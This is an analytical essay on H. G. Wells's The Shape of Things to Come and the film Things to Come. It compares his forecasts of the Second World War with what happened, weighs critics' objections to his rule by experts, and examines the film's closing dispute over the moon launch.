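# H. G. Wells's The Shape of Things to Come and the film Things to Come

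## The future Wells described in 1933

In September 1933 the English writer H. G. Wells published *The Shape of Things to Come*, a fictional history of the world from the First World War to the year 2106. An economic slump, a long war and a plague destroy the nation states, and pilots, engineers and scientists then build a world government from what remains. Wells also wrote the film *Things to Come*, which the producer Alexander Korda released in 1936. The film takes its politics from the book but has its own plot and dates, and closes with a speech about space travel. People still quote a line near the end of that speech, "All the universe or nothingness", when they argue about humanity's long-term future.

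Wells was in his late sixties when the book came out. He came from a shopkeeping family in Bromley, Kent, served an unhappy apprenticeship to a draper, and then won a scholarship to study biology in London under Thomas Henry Huxley, a prominent public defender of Darwin. *The Time Machine* (1895) and *The War of the Worlds* (1898) made his name as a novelist. In 1920 he published a popular history, *The Outline of History*, which sold more than two million copies. According to The Criterion Channel's essay *Things to Come*, it is hard now to imagine how famous he was by the 1930s as a novelist, historian, political commentator and forecaster.

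For most of that career he campaigned for what he called the World State, a single government of all humanity in place of sovereign nations. The political theorist Duncan Bell, in *Founding the World State*, dates the campaign from the first decade of the century to the end of the Second World War. Bell studies the years before the First World War and finds that two of Wells's plans in that period conflicted. Wells wanted the English-speaking peoples to unite as a "New Republic" from which a world state could grow, but he also supported a liberal kind of empire. By 1928, in *The Open Conspiracy*, he was asking a scientifically educated elite to lead the way. Such an arrangement is usually called technocracy, rule by unelected people who hold power because of their technical or scientific competence. The word was topical in 1933 because the American engineer Howard Scott had founded Technocracy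 Incorporated that January.

### A textbook from 2106

In the book's frame story, Dr Philip Raven, a diplomat at the League of Nations, has dreams in which he reads a history textbook from 2106, and he writes down what he can remember when he wakes. Raven dies in 1930 and his notes come to Wells. The rest of the book is supposedly Wells's edited version of them.

The device lets Wells assert causes flatly, skip whole decades, and treat his readers' politics as long over. He mentions Aldous Huxley, whose *Brave New World* had appeared the year before, as "one of the most brilliant of the reactionary writers". The device also deprives the book of most of the ordinary pleasures of a novel. The five parts have footnotes and references to historians, some real and some invented, and The Criterion Channel's critic writes that "there are no characters to speak of".

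A narrative of future events told in the voice of a later historian is now called a future history. Wells did not have the term. John W. Campbell Jr, the editor of the magazine *Astounding*, seems to have coined it in February 1941 when he printed a chart linking Robert Heinlein's stories, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Future Histories*. In the plain sense of the words, Wells's book is about as pure an example as exists. But some readers reserve the label for series of linked stories with characters, and the narrower definition in *Classic American Future History* excludes the book.

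### From slump to collapse

The first part runs from the First World War to 1933, and much of it is opinionated contemporary history. The invented events begin in the months just after publication. Franklin Roosevelt, in his first year as US president, fails to carry out the New Deal, his programme of relief, public works and regulation. Adolf Hitler, in his first year as German chancellor, tries and fails to revive the economy by rearming. Wells's historian writes that the year 1933 "closed in a phase of dismayed apprehension." Because both attempts at recovery fail, the Great Depression goes on for thirty years.

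Impoverished countries keep their armies and their border disputes, and by January 1940 a minor incident is enough to start a war. A Polish traveller on a train stopped at Danzig grimaces as he struggles with a badly fitting dental plate. A young Nazi on the platform takes this as a comment on his uniform and, after a scuffle, shoots him dead. Germany and Poland go to war, and other countries join in over the following years.

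Nobody can win the war. The armies bog down as they had in 1914–18, the air forces wreck each other's main cities, and submarines launch "air torpedoes", long-range missiles that carry weapons of mass destruction. The countries fighting were already close to economic collapse when the war began, and ten years of fighting make them collapse. In 1950 Edvard Beneš, the president of Czechoslovakia, initiates a general Suspension of Hostilities. It doesn't resolve the conflict, because no government is still strong enough to impose terms.

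Peace also comes too late to restart trade. The slump is ruining the neutral countries as well as the combatants, and nearly all governments stop functioning. Then in 1955 and 1956 a plague kills about half of humanity. War and poverty have left no working public authority to contain it, and the deaths destroy most of what remained of commerce and law. Large parts of the world go back to something like medieval life.

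Pilots and technicians from the old air forces keep one system running, a network of usable airfields. Once the ministries have gone, these airmen control the surviving transport, so only their power reaches across the world. This is how Wells gets from ruin to the World State. Each disaster also removes possible opponents, so by the late 1950s the airmen have hardly any serious rivals left. The remaining century and a half goes roughly as follows.

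- **1965:** The technicians who run the surviving air and sea routes meet at Basra, in Iraq, and begin to organise the world's transport and trade.
- **1978:** A second conference at Basra turns that organisation into a world government. Behind it stands the Modern State, Wells's name for the movement of technically trained people who staff and direct it.
- **To about 2059:** The government passes through its authoritarian phase, the Air Dictatorship.
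- **About 2059:** A bloodless coup sends the dictators into honourable retirement, and the state starts to wither away.
- **2106:** The textbook ends, in a world that aims to bring every citizen up to the intellectual level of the great geniuses of the past.

### The forecast and the war that came

The real war began six years after publication, at dawn on 1 September 1939, when German forces attacked the Polish military depot on the Westerplatte, in Danzig's harbour, and crossed the Polish frontier elsewhere. Wells had the place right and the date wrong by four months. The table compares his main forecasts with what happened.

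| | Wells's history | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the war | Danzig, January 1940 | Danzig and the Polish frontier, September 1939 |
| Cities | Both sides bomb them heavily | Both sides bombed them heavily |
| Poland | Holds Germany to a stalemate | Fell in about five weeks |
| Britain | Stays neutral | Declared war on 3 September 1939 |
| France and the Soviet Union | Play a marginal part | Germany conquered France in 1940; the Soviet Union bore most of the land war against Germany |
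| United States and Japan | Fight without a result | Japan surrendered in 1945 |
| Austria | Joins Germany during the war | Germany annexed it in 1938 |
| Tanks | Prove useless | Led the German advances of 1939–41 |
| Missiles from submarines | In use during the war | Arrived in the decades after it |
| The New Deal | Roosevelt fails to carry it out | Roosevelt carried out much of it |
| Nazism | Falls apart and leaves no trace | Conquered most of Europe and murdered about six million Jews |
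| End of the war | Exhaustion in 1950, no victor | Allied victory in 1945 |

The successful predictions near the top of that table did much for Wells's reputation as a prophet. When he died in 1946, the playwright J. B. Priestley worked the book's title into his tribute, in a passage that Harry Wood quotes in *Competing Prophets*, a study of Wells and future-war fiction. Wood thinks the reputation is largely deserved, and points to earlier stories in which Wells imagined armoured vehicles (1903) and atomic bombs (1914). Wood also reports other critics' complaint that Wells's fame has hidden his competitors, among them George Griffith, whose 1893 best-seller had airships setting off a world war. One fair way to judge the 1933 forecast, then, is to compare it with what other people expected at the time.

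Many of Wells's contemporaries expected trouble at Danzig. The Treaty of Versailles had given Poland a strip of land to the Baltic, the Polish Corridor, which cut East Prussia off from the rest of Germany. It had also made the largely German port of Danzig a Free City under the League of Nations. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Polish Corridor*, an article of September 1931, calls the area a "danger spot to the peace of Europe" and quotes a Polish professor as saying that his country "will sooner or later clash with Germany". A year later, the Auckland Star's *Danzig Corridor* (1932) ran on page nine under the headline "Europe's powder magazine". Its source was a Berlin correspondent back from a tour of East Prussia, who had found whole towns practising gas drill while German aircraft, pretending to be Polish, staged mock raids. The dispute was already news as far away as New Zealand, so Wells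 needed no special foresight to set his war at Danzig.

The bombing of cities was even more widely expected. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister and then a senior Conservative member of the government, made the most famous prediction of it ten months before Wells's book appeared. In *A Fear for the Future*, Baldwin (1932) told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He argued that bombers would come in at 20,000 feet or higher, and that each defended sector would contain anything from ten to hundreds of cubic miles of air, often full of cloud. No country could put up enough fighters to search it. The only defence, he said, was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. He ended by speaking of the day "when the next war comes and European civilization is wiped out", which is also the plot of Wells's book.

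Historians call this idea the knock-out blow from the air, meaning sudden bombing so heavy that a nation would collapse within days or weeks, before it could mobilise. Holman (2014) shows in *The Next War in the Air* that the theory became a consensus during the 1920s and nearly an orthodoxy in the 1930s, among both pacifists and militarists. It grew partly from Wells's own novel *The War in the Air* (1908), so in 1933 he was repeating a fear that the public already held and that he had helped to create.

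The fear was also exaggerated. German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941 did far less damage than people had expected during the Munich crisis of 1938, when hundreds of thousands fled London, and Holman concludes that the knock-out blow was a myth. This weakens the second row of the table. Wells was right that air forces would bomb cities but wrong about what bombing would do to the countries bombed, which his story depends on. The general collapse that follows his war was not especially original either. In *The last knock-out blow*, a post on his research blog Airminded, Holman summarises a 1940 novel by Herbert Best in which air raids cut communications, armies dissolve into roaming bands and nations cease to exist. He calls it an "utterly classic" example of the type and says its outline strongly recalls *The Shape of Things to Come*.

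The date is the most impressive of the correct predictions, because informed people did not agree on it. In the same speech, Baldwin said he expected no great war "just yet" and thought few of the colleagues around him would live to see one. Wells put the war a little over six years away, and it came in six. Someone who picked a month at random from the twenty years after 1933 would land within four months of September 1939 roughly one time in thirty. That is a good result for a single guess, but a less impressive one given how many next-war novels there were, since one writer or another was likely to come close.

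Wells was badly wrong about why the war would happen. In his book, it begins by accident, among governments too poor and too stupid to stop it. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, Hitler began systematically provoking a conflict over Danzig and the Corridor in early 1939 "as a pretext for the war of conquest he was planning". Rearmament fails in Wells's Germany, but it gave the real Germany an army that could overrun Poland in weeks.

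The slump did push Europe towards war, as Wells expected, including in Danzig itself. The world crisis hit the city hard in the early 1930s, its German residents blamed the Poles for sending trade to the new port of Gdynia, and support for the local Nazi party rose, as *Poland, the Danzig Question and the Outbreak of the Second World War* recounts. But Wells imagined that hard times would leave every government feeble, when in fact they helped bring to power a government that wanted a war and soon had the means to fight one.

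That mistake explains most of the others. A weak Germany cannot beat Poland, so the war drags on, Britain can stay out of it, and Nazism fades away as an embarrassment. Wells does foresee terrible suffering for Jews, but at the hands of mobs in the chaos of the 1950s, because his Nazi state is too feeble to organise mass murder. He had some grounds for knowing what the Nazis were like, since they had burned his books in Berlin in May 1933, but he underrated how capable they would be.

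Most of the accurate forecasts are therefore about the first weeks of his war, and they cover matters on which many people already agreed. His political argument depends on what happens after that. Wells had argued for a World State for some thirty years before he wrote this history of how one comes about. In The Criterion Channel's reading, he included the catastrophe because nothing less would bring his technocrats to power. They can take over only if the existing governments disappear. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union came out of the real war with their governments intact and far larger forces than they had at the start, so there would have been no power vacuum for Wells's airmen to fill.

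## Should experts rule the world? Wells's case and his critics

Wells wrongly predicted that governments would collapse in the 1940s, but that error does not settle whether experts should rule when governments do fail. He never sets out his case for expert rule in one place. Because the book is written as a history textbook, readers have to piece the argument together from the story.

### The argument inside the story

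Wells's case for rule by experts begins with the weakness of sovereign states. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, he argues that by the 1930s industry had outgrown the money system, politics had failed to adapt, and the old order "had no inherent power of recovery". In his account, separate governments could neither end the slump nor keep out of war, and nobody had worked out an alternative.

The alternative comes from Gustave de Windt, an invented scholar who writes in a London library while the old order collapses. He sets out to develop a science of group psychology, which the historian in *The Shape of Things to Come* thinks was as undeveloped in 1932 as physical science had been in 1663, when nobody could have designed an aeroplane. His practical plan is built on the nucleus, a small group of trained people who learn the same account of how societies hold together, teach it, and gather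 sympathisers. Nuclei spread over the world and sustain the new transport authority, much as the Communist Party had sustained the Bolsheviks.

De Windt also rejects what he calls the Principle of Opposition, by which a rival party in parliament stands ready to resist the government and replace it. He thinks this wasteful, though most democrats think it healthy. In 1973, when the movement is growing too fast and starting to quarrel, a member of the World Council named Fedor Galland reminds everyone of de Windt's chapters on opposition. "We cannot afford bickering; we must not thwart and waste each other," he says. That is good advice for a crew who all want their engine to run, but citizens often disagree about goals, so Wells needs some way of bringing them to agree.

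First, though, the existing governments collapse. In 1958 a former British attaché has lunch at the White House with President Benito Caruso, who serves pork and vegetables he has raised himself. Caruso's term has expired, but his elected successor vanished on the way to Washington, and only about a third of the states still send members to Congress. The United States still exists in law, but it can no longer collect its taxes or enforce its laws, so it cannot stop anyone who offers to get trade moving again.

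The airmen can offer that. By 1970 their Transport Control has as many as 25,000 aeroplanes in the air at once and is building scores of cargo ships. With two sister bodies, for supplies and food, it employs about two million people and pays them in its own "energy dollars". By 1975, Wells writes, it has "a practical ownership of the trade in staple products throughout the world". Yet it produces at most an eighth as much as it buys and sells. Its power comes from controlling transport and issuing a currency that people everywhere will accept.

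Only Fellows of the Modern State Society, who must pass a technical qualification and accept its discipline, can vote. They elect delegates to a central council. In 1975 there are only about a million Fellows worldwide.

Wells has a good answer to anyone who would rather leave the survivors alone than put them under unelected experts. The survivors would end up under local bosses, who are also unelected. As soon as the airmen start buying crops, moneylenders, landlords and local bosses reappear between them and the growers. Peasants fall into debt. Local authorities create more offences to get convict labour, and an official report of 1976 finds that in many districts the practice "is hardly distinguishable from kidnapping".

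Wells expects the movement to outlast its opponents by educating the next generation. By 1975 its schools have between seven and eight million pupils, who learn science, world history and Basic English, a simplified English with a core of about 850 words. Wells's historian says that no revolution is secure "until it has completely altered the educational system of the community". Once a generation has grown up with the same training, the dictators have little left to enforce and can be retired.

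### What the regime does

The Air Dictatorship is at its harshest under a second World Council, which rules for nearly forty years. Some of the book's invented historians call this period the Puritan Tyranny. The new, unelected rulers push out their predecessors by working harder. They suppress the old novels and plays, which one censor calls "fever rags", and jail people for "hate incitement". Between 2000 and 2040 they demolish or disinfect every home on Earth. Cholera, typhus, measles, syphilis and about twenty other diseases disappear. The Council is so afraid of idleness that it holds back labour-saving machines and invents work to keep everyone busy.

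The campaign against religion starts earlier and partly by accident. Italian Fascists seize an aircraft factory near Turin and an aerodrome at Ostia, outside Rome, and the Pope comes to Ostia to bless three new aeroplanes. The air police have orders to use as little violence as possible and to drop gas only if they meet armed resistance. Their commander, Luigi Roselli, dislikes priests and drops it anyway. The gas only knocks people out for about thirty-six hours, but the clergy think they are dying, and a falling container kills a young priest. Wells has his historian call the act an "outrage" and quote an airman who admired the priests' courage. Even so, the world government concludes from the affair that it must abolish religion altogether.

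The air police then close the main holy places of Mecca, and only about twenty mosques survive, preserved as architecture. The government crushes the Catholic Church in Italy, then Ireland, then Latin America. It shuts the kosher butchers and presses Jews to assimilate until they no longer exist as a separate people, though it also jails others for inciting hatred. Basic English grows into a world language and displaces Arabic. The state gives people it condemns to death a painless poison tablet and lets them choose the time and place, which recalls the death of Socrates.

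Schooling explains most of this. A government that wants to shape every new generation cannot share the job with churches, mosques and synagogues. Wells's historian judges that "the good was beyond all measure greater than the evil", but he grew up inside the system he is judging. If a regime controls what everyone learns, their later approval is poor evidence that it was right.

### The artist's notebooks

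Wells does let one dissenter talk at length. Ariston Theotocopulos, a painter, keeps notebooks in cipher for thirty-seven years, until his death in 2062. He longs to fly, but private aeroplanes no longer exist and only Fellows may be pilots. The authorities set him to paint a frieze of elephants on a wall near Alassio, on the Italian coast, and he thinks the wall should come down. The new road beside it is 112 metres wide and almost empty. One day he complains that "some damned official flying overhead on his way to preventing something" has spoiled his work.

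These are some of the liveliest pages in the book, and Wells plainly sympathises. His historian agrees that the great roads were a mistake and says they show "mental coagulation". Still, Theotocopulos objects mainly to ugliness and interference. By 2027 he wants a "change of régime", and he later compares the change to a chick hatching: "The shell has to be broken. But the shell had to be there." So Wells's chief dissenter accepts that the dictatorship was necessary and argues only about how long it should last. The believers whose churches it closed have no diarist, and even the account of the gassing at Ostia comes from an airman's letter.

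### Pilots, laboratories and tyrants

The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges disputed the assumption that technicians would make good rulers. In his 1936 review of the film, he remarked that Wells hated tyrants and loved laboratories, and so expected laboratory workers to unite a world that tyrants had wrecked. Borges objected that nearly all the tyrants of the time owed their power to their control of technology. His example was Italy's recent conquest of Abyssinia, which pilots and drivers had carried out.

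Wells had seen part of this. The Fascists at Ostia have airmen too, and their commander on the ground is Roselli's half-brother, so the brothers are divided by their beliefs rather than by technical skill. But then technical skill can't be the reason to trust Wells's rulers. If they deserve trust, it is because they share a moral and political training. More than a third of the World Council in 2017 comes from just three schools, and this shared training makes their government closer to rule by a religious order than to rule by engineers.

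George Orwell made the same point with more evidence. Early in 1941 Wells told newspaper readers that German air power "has been largely spent". Germany then overran the Balkans and invaded Russia. In *Wells, Hitler and the World State*, Orwell (1941) traced the mistake to Wells's lifelong habit of putting science, planning and aeroplanes on one side of history and war, religion and nationalism on the other, when Hitler had combined them. "Modern Germany is far more scientific than England, and far more barbarous," Orwell wrote, and much of what Wells had worked for was "physically there in Nazi Germany".

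Orwell also thought Wells misunderstood what makes people act. He argued that Britons had held out mainly from patriotism and that Russians were fighting for the sacred soil of the fatherland, but "hardly a human creature is willing to shed a pint of blood" for the sensible world Wells proposed. Orwell accepted that a planned society run by scientists would probably prevail sooner or later, but he didn't believe it was close.

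Wells took the essay badly. He and Orwell had got on well enough over supper that April, and Orwell's wife, Eileen O'Shaughnessy, had asked him to dinner in return. *Orwell’s row with Wells* (Kultura Press, 2023) recounts that the essay came out between the invitation and the dinner, and that the evening ended in a quarrel. Wells made his most substantial reply the next year, after Orwell repeated the charge in a broadcast. In a letter to *The Listener*, he denied that he had ever thought science would save the world. He wrote that he had warned since his earliest books that mankind would be destroyed unless it adapted its institutions to its inventions.

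The letter is fair to the early novels, but it does not rebut Orwell's main point, because the Nazis had adapted their institutions to modern inventions very effectively. Wells has a better defence in the 1933 book. Orwell said the Bolsheviks had brought in a "Rule of the Saints", a military despotism, where Wells had expected common sense. Eight years earlier, Wells's historian had called the second Council "this rule of the new saints". Wells knew that his experts could turn into zealots, but he thought the zealotry would pass and the result would be worth it.

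### Huxley's island of Alphas

Aldous Huxley had raised a different doubt, about the kind of population Wells wanted to create. In *Brave New World* (1932), a world government manufactures people in castes, from clever Alphas down to Epsilons made stupid enough to tolerate drudgery. One of the rulers, Mustapha Mond, explains why by describing an experiment. The government once cleared Cyprus and settled it with 22,000 Alphas. Those with dull jobs schemed to get better ones, and those with good jobs schemed to keep them. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. When 19,000 were dead, the survivors asked the government to take charge again.

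Wells answers by describing a society of Alphas that works. Over several generations, schooling lifts the whole working class into the educated middle class. Machines do most of the labour, and young people do the rest during two years of compulsory service. This answers Huxley's objection better than it may seem, because if everyone does the same drudgery at the same age, nobody has much to gain by scheming to avoid it. But neither story is evidence of how such a society would turn out, since each author invented the experiment and chose the result.

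Wells's answer to Huxley is partly a milder form of the world Huxley feared. The book calls Huxley a reactionary, but in the same passage Wells's historian concedes that he correctly foretold how the second Council would have "tidied up" the world. Both writers also imagine governments that hold back labour-saving inventions. Mond's government suppresses them because it thinks leisure would make the lower castes miserable, while Wells's Council restrains them because it fears leisure for everyone. Maxim Shadurski, in *H. G. Wells’s Interwar Utopias*, finds that Wells's World State improves people through eugenics, or selective breeding, as well as through education.

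People also disagree about what counts as improvement. The Marxist critic Christopher Caudwell pointed out in *Studies in a Dying Culture* (1938) that other people have their own standards of reason and justice, and that Wells's perfectly reasonable states "do not appeal to them at all". Religious readers found the morals of these states unjust, and businessmen thought they gave scientists too much importance. Wells's story has no argument that would win such people over. Instead, they grow old, sit in the sun "rather protestingly", and die, while the new schools educate their grandchildren.

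### Who would make them leave?

Rex Warner's novel *The Aerodrome* (1941) is about what that kind of training does to the rulers. An air force takes over an English village. Its leader, the Air Vice-Marshal, despises the villagers' drinking, muddle and family secrets, and tells his recruits to give up their parents and have no children. The narrator joins, admires the order and efficiency, and slowly comes to prefer the village. Some readers take the novel as an answer to Wells, and the resemblance is plain, though direct influence is harder to show.

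Warner's airmen become efficient by giving up the attachments that might have made them merciful. Wells's historians say something similar about the second Council, which "had pulled up the soil with the weeds" by suppressing ordinary desires along with the old superstitions. But Wells's dictators resign and go home, while Warner's Air Vice-Marshal stays in power until a plane crash removes him.

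The Council's rule ends after a dispute about clothes. The education authorities lift its thirty-year-old ban on naked athletics, and the Council calls a conference at Mégève, in the French Alps, to reassert itself. By then its authority has been weakening for a decade. Officials send its orders back marked "insufficient", and when it demands obedience, the educators publish an argument on "the social harmfulness of unquestioning obedience". At the conference Eric Gunnarsson, the youngest member of the Council, asks who is to govern the world. "No need to govern the world," replies Emil Donadieu, who speaks for the educators. He says the departments for food, housing, transport and the rest can run themselves. "Yes," says Gunnarsson, "but—", and Wells writes that with these words he "vanishes from history".

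Gunnarsson deserved an answer. The departments at Mégève keep all their powers and lose the only body above them, and Wells does not explain who decides when they disagree, or how anyone outside them could get rid of a bad one. The Council's fall is also awkward for de Windt, who had banned organised opposition, because something very like it frees the world. The founders had put education and law under a research department that the Council did not fully control, and that department ends the dictatorship by criticising the Council's orders and refusing to carry them out.

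Wells later wanted people to have firmer protection than their rulers' good sense. *The New World Order* (Wells, 1940) has a chapter on a "Declaration of the Rights of Man", and he campaigned for one during the war. In the 1933 book, people receive their freedoms when the Council leaves, but a declaration of rights would bind a world government from its first day. That makes sense only if its experts might abuse their power.

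### Whether ruin has to come first

The book gives two different reasons why the world unites only after it has collapsed. One is that before 1950 "there was no comprehensive plan upon which it could unify". If so, a good enough plan might have worked without the war and the plague. The other is that disaster makes people want to unite. Before 1914, Wells writes, only "a few exceptional persons" saw that a world order was possible, and afterwards it became the "desperate hope" of a growing multitude. The airmen's rise fits the second reason, because they spread their system easily through a "prostrate and bankrupt" world and run into trouble as soon as people have enough to eat.

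If a plan is enough to bring about the World State, its supporters should write and persuade, as Wells did for most of his life. But if the World State can only come after ruin, they have a reason to let things get worse, and would be gambling that the survivors turn out to be Wells's airmen rather than the local bosses.

Orwell doubted that persuasion could work, because the sensible people who agreed with Wells had no power, and none of the five great military states would submit to a world government. In 1941 Wells wanted a world federation to control air power, and Orwell replied, "The whole question is how we are to get it." In December 1944, governments met in Chicago to agree rules for postwar civil flying. Their convention begins by recognising every state's complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air above its territory.

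## The film and its closing argument about space

The airmen in Wells's book never have to win over a working government, and in the film they barely argue with anyone. *Things to Come* covers a century in about an hour and a half, so it jumps from the ruins to the finished World State. Wells devotes the final part to a dispute that is not in the book, over whether a peaceful and prosperous humanity should go into space.

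### How Korda and Wells made it

Alexander Korda, a Hungarian-born producer working in Britain, admired Wells and asked him to adapt the book. They reached a deal in 1934. It covered four scripts, according to a blog post by Cooper (2008), though only two became films. Korda promised Wells complete control over the writing.

Wells's first treatment, "Whither Mankind?", drew on *The Shape of Things to Come* and on *The Work, Wealth and Happiness of Mankind*, his 1931 survey of economic life. Criterion's *10 Things I Learned* (2013) traces the treatment's title to a lecture in which he called for a world government with an international air police. The treatment had many ideas but too few events, and the screenwriter Lajos Bíró sent Korda a detailed memo about its faults. Wells started again, and in the introduction to the screenplay, which he published before the film came out, he admitted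 that "a new story has been invented".

Korda hired William Cameron Menzies, an American best known for designing films, to direct it. Wells told the crew in one of his memos to do the opposite of whatever Fritz Lang had done in *Metropolis* (1927). The budget was somewhere between £260,000 and £300,000, and James Steffen, writing for Turner Classic Movies, calls the film easily the most expensive British production of its day.

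Sources disagree about whether the film recovered its cost. The Criterion Channel says its receipts fell far short, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it a box-office failure. But one figure given for its earnings is £350,000, and reissues seem to have eventually made it profitable. These accounts may be compatible, because cinemas and distributors take their share before a producer receives any money.

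The rough cut ran for 130 minutes. The British censors saw 117 minutes, the London audience in February 1936 saw about 109, and the longest surviving version runs for 97. Much of the missing material was dialogue, including parts of the argument about space. A continuity script, a line-by-line record of a longer version, preserves the missing dialogue, and DVD Talk's *The Things That Came Out of Things to Come* (1997) compares the script with a later print.

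### Everytown in 1940, 1970 and 2036

At Christmas 1940 in Everytown, a city that looks a lot like London, John Cabal fears that war is coming, but his friend Passworthy laughs off the idea. Bombers come that night. Cabal becomes a pilot, shoots down an enemy airman and tries to help him, but the man dies of the poison gas he was carrying.

The war continues into the 1960s, and a plague called the wandering sickness kills half of humanity. By 1970 a warlord known as the Boss rules what is left of Everytown. He has ended the plague by ordering his men to shoot the sick, and he is now fighting the people of the nearby hills for coal and shale to fuel his old biplanes. Then an elderly Cabal lands in a new aircraft. He belongs to Wings Over the World, a Basra-based organisation of surviving airmen and engineers that has outlawed war and is rebuilding civilisation around the Mediterranean. The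 Boss locks him up, but a mechanic escapes in a repaired plane to fetch help. Gigantic aircraft drop the "Gas of Peace", which puts the town to sleep and kills only the Boss.

A long montage of machinery takes the story to 2036. Everytown is now an underground city without war or disease, and Oswald Cabal, John's grandson, heads the government. Engineers have built an enormous gun to fire two people around the moon. Theotocopulos, a sculptor, rouses a crowd to smash the gun. Oswald fires it early, sending up his daughter Catherine and Maurice Passworthy. He defends the decision to Maurice's father, Raymond, as the capsule recedes into the night sky.

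Wells carried over the war of 1940, the plague, the airmen of Basra and the sleeping gas from the book to the film. Everytown, the two families, the Boss and the moon shot are new. The book's history runs to 2106, and its great projects are all on Earth. A critic at the film site Scifist says the book ends with a flight around the moon in 2036, but admits to not having read it.

The montage also skips the Air Dictatorship. In the book, 2036 falls within the dictatorship's harshest period, under the second Council. Viewers see the white city but not the coercion used to build it, so Oswald's government looks much gentler than its counterpart in the book.

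Theotocopulos has changed even more. In the book he longs to fly and officials forbid it, while in the film he wants to stop two other people from flying. Wells first cast Ernest Thesiger, who played Theotocopulos as a sensitive artist in the manner of El Greco, whose surname the character shares. According to Criterion, Wells then decided he wanted someone more robust and had Cedric Hardwicke reshoot the part.

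### The first reviews

Reviewers admired the look of the film more than its dialogue. C. A. Lejeune of the *Observer* wrote that there had "never been anything like" it. Graham Greene, in *The Spectator*, thought the first third magnificent and the air raid terrifying, but called the dialogue "smug and sentimental". *Variety*'s review found the film lacking in feeling. The *New Republic*'s Otis Ferguson compared the hygienic World State to "a pure-food restaurant", and Borges, who objected to the rule of technicians, thought the film's heaven even less charming than its hell. The ruined city was more exciting than the clean one, which was awkward for Wells because he wanted the first to frighten people and the second to inspire them.

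In February 1937 D. W. F. Mayer attacked the space gun in the journal of the British Interplanetary Society, a small group of space enthusiasts that included the young Arthur C. Clarke. "Play the game, Mr. Wells!" he wrote. Air & Space Magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket* reports Mayer's calculation that the launch would press on a 120-pound passenger with a force of 435 tons, about 8,000 times the passenger's weight.

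The gun is also too short to launch people safely. Ptak (2019), a bookseller who blogs about the history of science, puts its height at 1,500 feet, or 457 metres. A capsule has to reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth. To gain a speed *v* over a distance *d*, it must accelerate at an average of *v*²/2*d*, which here is about 14,000 times gravity. A rocket avoids this by gaining speed over several minutes, and engineers had already flown small ones. Kenneth George Godwin, whom Scifist quotes, thinks that Wells chose a gun as a symbol of weapons turned into tools of progress. But under real physics the launch would kill both passengers, so Raymond Passworthy is right to be afraid, and the mob would have saved two lives by wrecking the gun.

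### The case against the moon shot

San José State University's *Dialogue from Things to Come* transcribes a scene in which Theotocopulos admits that the new order has built a great city, prolonged life and conquered nature. But he asks whether the world is "any jollier" than in the old days, when life was "hot and short and merry". He also says that people already dislike the idea of shooting human beings into "hard frozen darkness" and only need a leader.

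His televised speech has a better argument. He says that progress "is not living" and should only prepare people for living. Wells's engineers have ended war and disease. If this was worth doing because it lets people live well, people should at some point start living well, but a society that treats each success as preparation for the next may never enjoy any of them.

He also compares Oswald to the father in a Greek tragedy who offers up his daughter to evil gods. The father is Agamemnon, who sacrifices Iphigenia so that his fleet can sail to Troy. The surviving print lacks ten lines just before the comparison. DVD Talk reports that in these lines Theotocopulos praises the order and knowledge of the new world, but objects that ordinary people must keep making sacrifices for "the species", even of their lives. Raymond Passworthy also calls the launch human sacrifice, in another passage that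 Korda's editors removed. Without these lines, the opposition seems more hostile to science and less worried about individuals than Wells wrote it.

Even at full length, Wells gives his rebels a poor position to defend. Theotocopulos wants to halt all progress, presumably including medicine, and he seems to forget that short lives were usually unpleasant. The crowd goes straight from a speech to an attack. In a review on Turner Classic Movies, Glenn Erickson calls the dispute "a cheat" because Wells denies the opposing side any credibility. Scifist adds that the historical Luddites objected to particular machines that put textile workers out of a job, not to progress itself.

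Oswald also has a defence. Catherine and Maurice want to go, and she has told Maurice that her father can't send "anybody's child" but his own. Oswald, the head of the government, therefore bears the same risk as Passworthy, who has little say in the matter. In a missing speech, Oswald says that he loves Catherine and compares her with others who take risks for progress on the sea floor or beside lakes of molten metal. He says that the world will never be safe and that "there's no happiness in safety". This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that staying at home removes all danger, but it does less to show that this particular risk is worth taking.

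### Cabal's answer, line by line

The last conversation takes place beside a giant telescope. The fullest transcript is on the blog Tellers of Weird Tales, and it differs from the version at Turner Classic Movies in a few small words.

Passworthy begins by saying that what "we" have done is monstrous, and Cabal replies that what "they" have done is magnificent. Passworthy is thinking about two fathers who let their children go. By changing the pronoun, Cabal credits the children and leaves out the fathers' responsibility.

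Passworthy next asks whether they will come back. Cabal says yes, and that they will go again until someone lands on the moon. Passworthy asks what happens if they don't come back, and Cabal replies, "Then, presently, others will go." Passworthy was asking about his son, but Cabal answers as if the question were whether the programme will continue.

So Passworthy asks for an age of happiness and some rest. Cabal replies that the individual gets rest enough, "too much and too soon", and that we call it death, but that for humanity there is "no rest and no ending". This is the most quotable part of the exchange, but one of the weakest steps in the argument. Passworthy means rest that people are alive to enjoy, such as peace, leisure and freedom from fear for their children. Cabal talks about death instead, and never explains why a whole society could not have the rest Passworthy wants.

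Cabal goes on to list what humanity must conquer: this planet, "all the laws of mind and matter", the other planets and finally the stars. After all that, he says of man, "still he will be beginning". The list combines expansion into space with the study of mind and matter, which people can pursue without leaving Earth. Cabal sets no final goal and doesn't promise that expansion will ever bring humanity to a better condition in which it can stop, so he must think the effort itself is worthwhile.

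Passworthy objects once more that humans are "such little creatures", fragile and weak, "little animals". He means that they are easily hurt and that more powerful people should be careful with them. Cabal uses "animals" in a different sense. If we are no more than animals, he says, we must snatch our scraps of happiness, "live and suffer and pass", and matter no more than other animals do. The choice, he says, is between all the universe and nothingness, and he asks, "Which shall it be?"

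Cabal's "if" suggests that he doesn't think humans are only animals. He describes the animal's life in order to reject it, and his appeal depends on Passworthy wanting to be something more. Terence Hanley, who writes Tellers of Weird Tales, treats the "if" as an excuse and thinks that Cabal, and probably Wells, believes humans are only animals.

### Insignificance or extinction

Cabal uses "nothingness" to mean insignificance, though the line on its own sounds like a warning that humanity must leave the Earth or die out. Just before it, he describes creatures that live, suffer and pass without mattering much, and they have to exist to do any of that.

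Raymond Massey's performance supports this reading. Hanley notes that Massey looks down, towards the Earth or his own body, when he says "this", and up at the stars when he says "that". The stars are "all the universe", so "nothingness" must be the life that Cabal and Passworthy already have on Earth.

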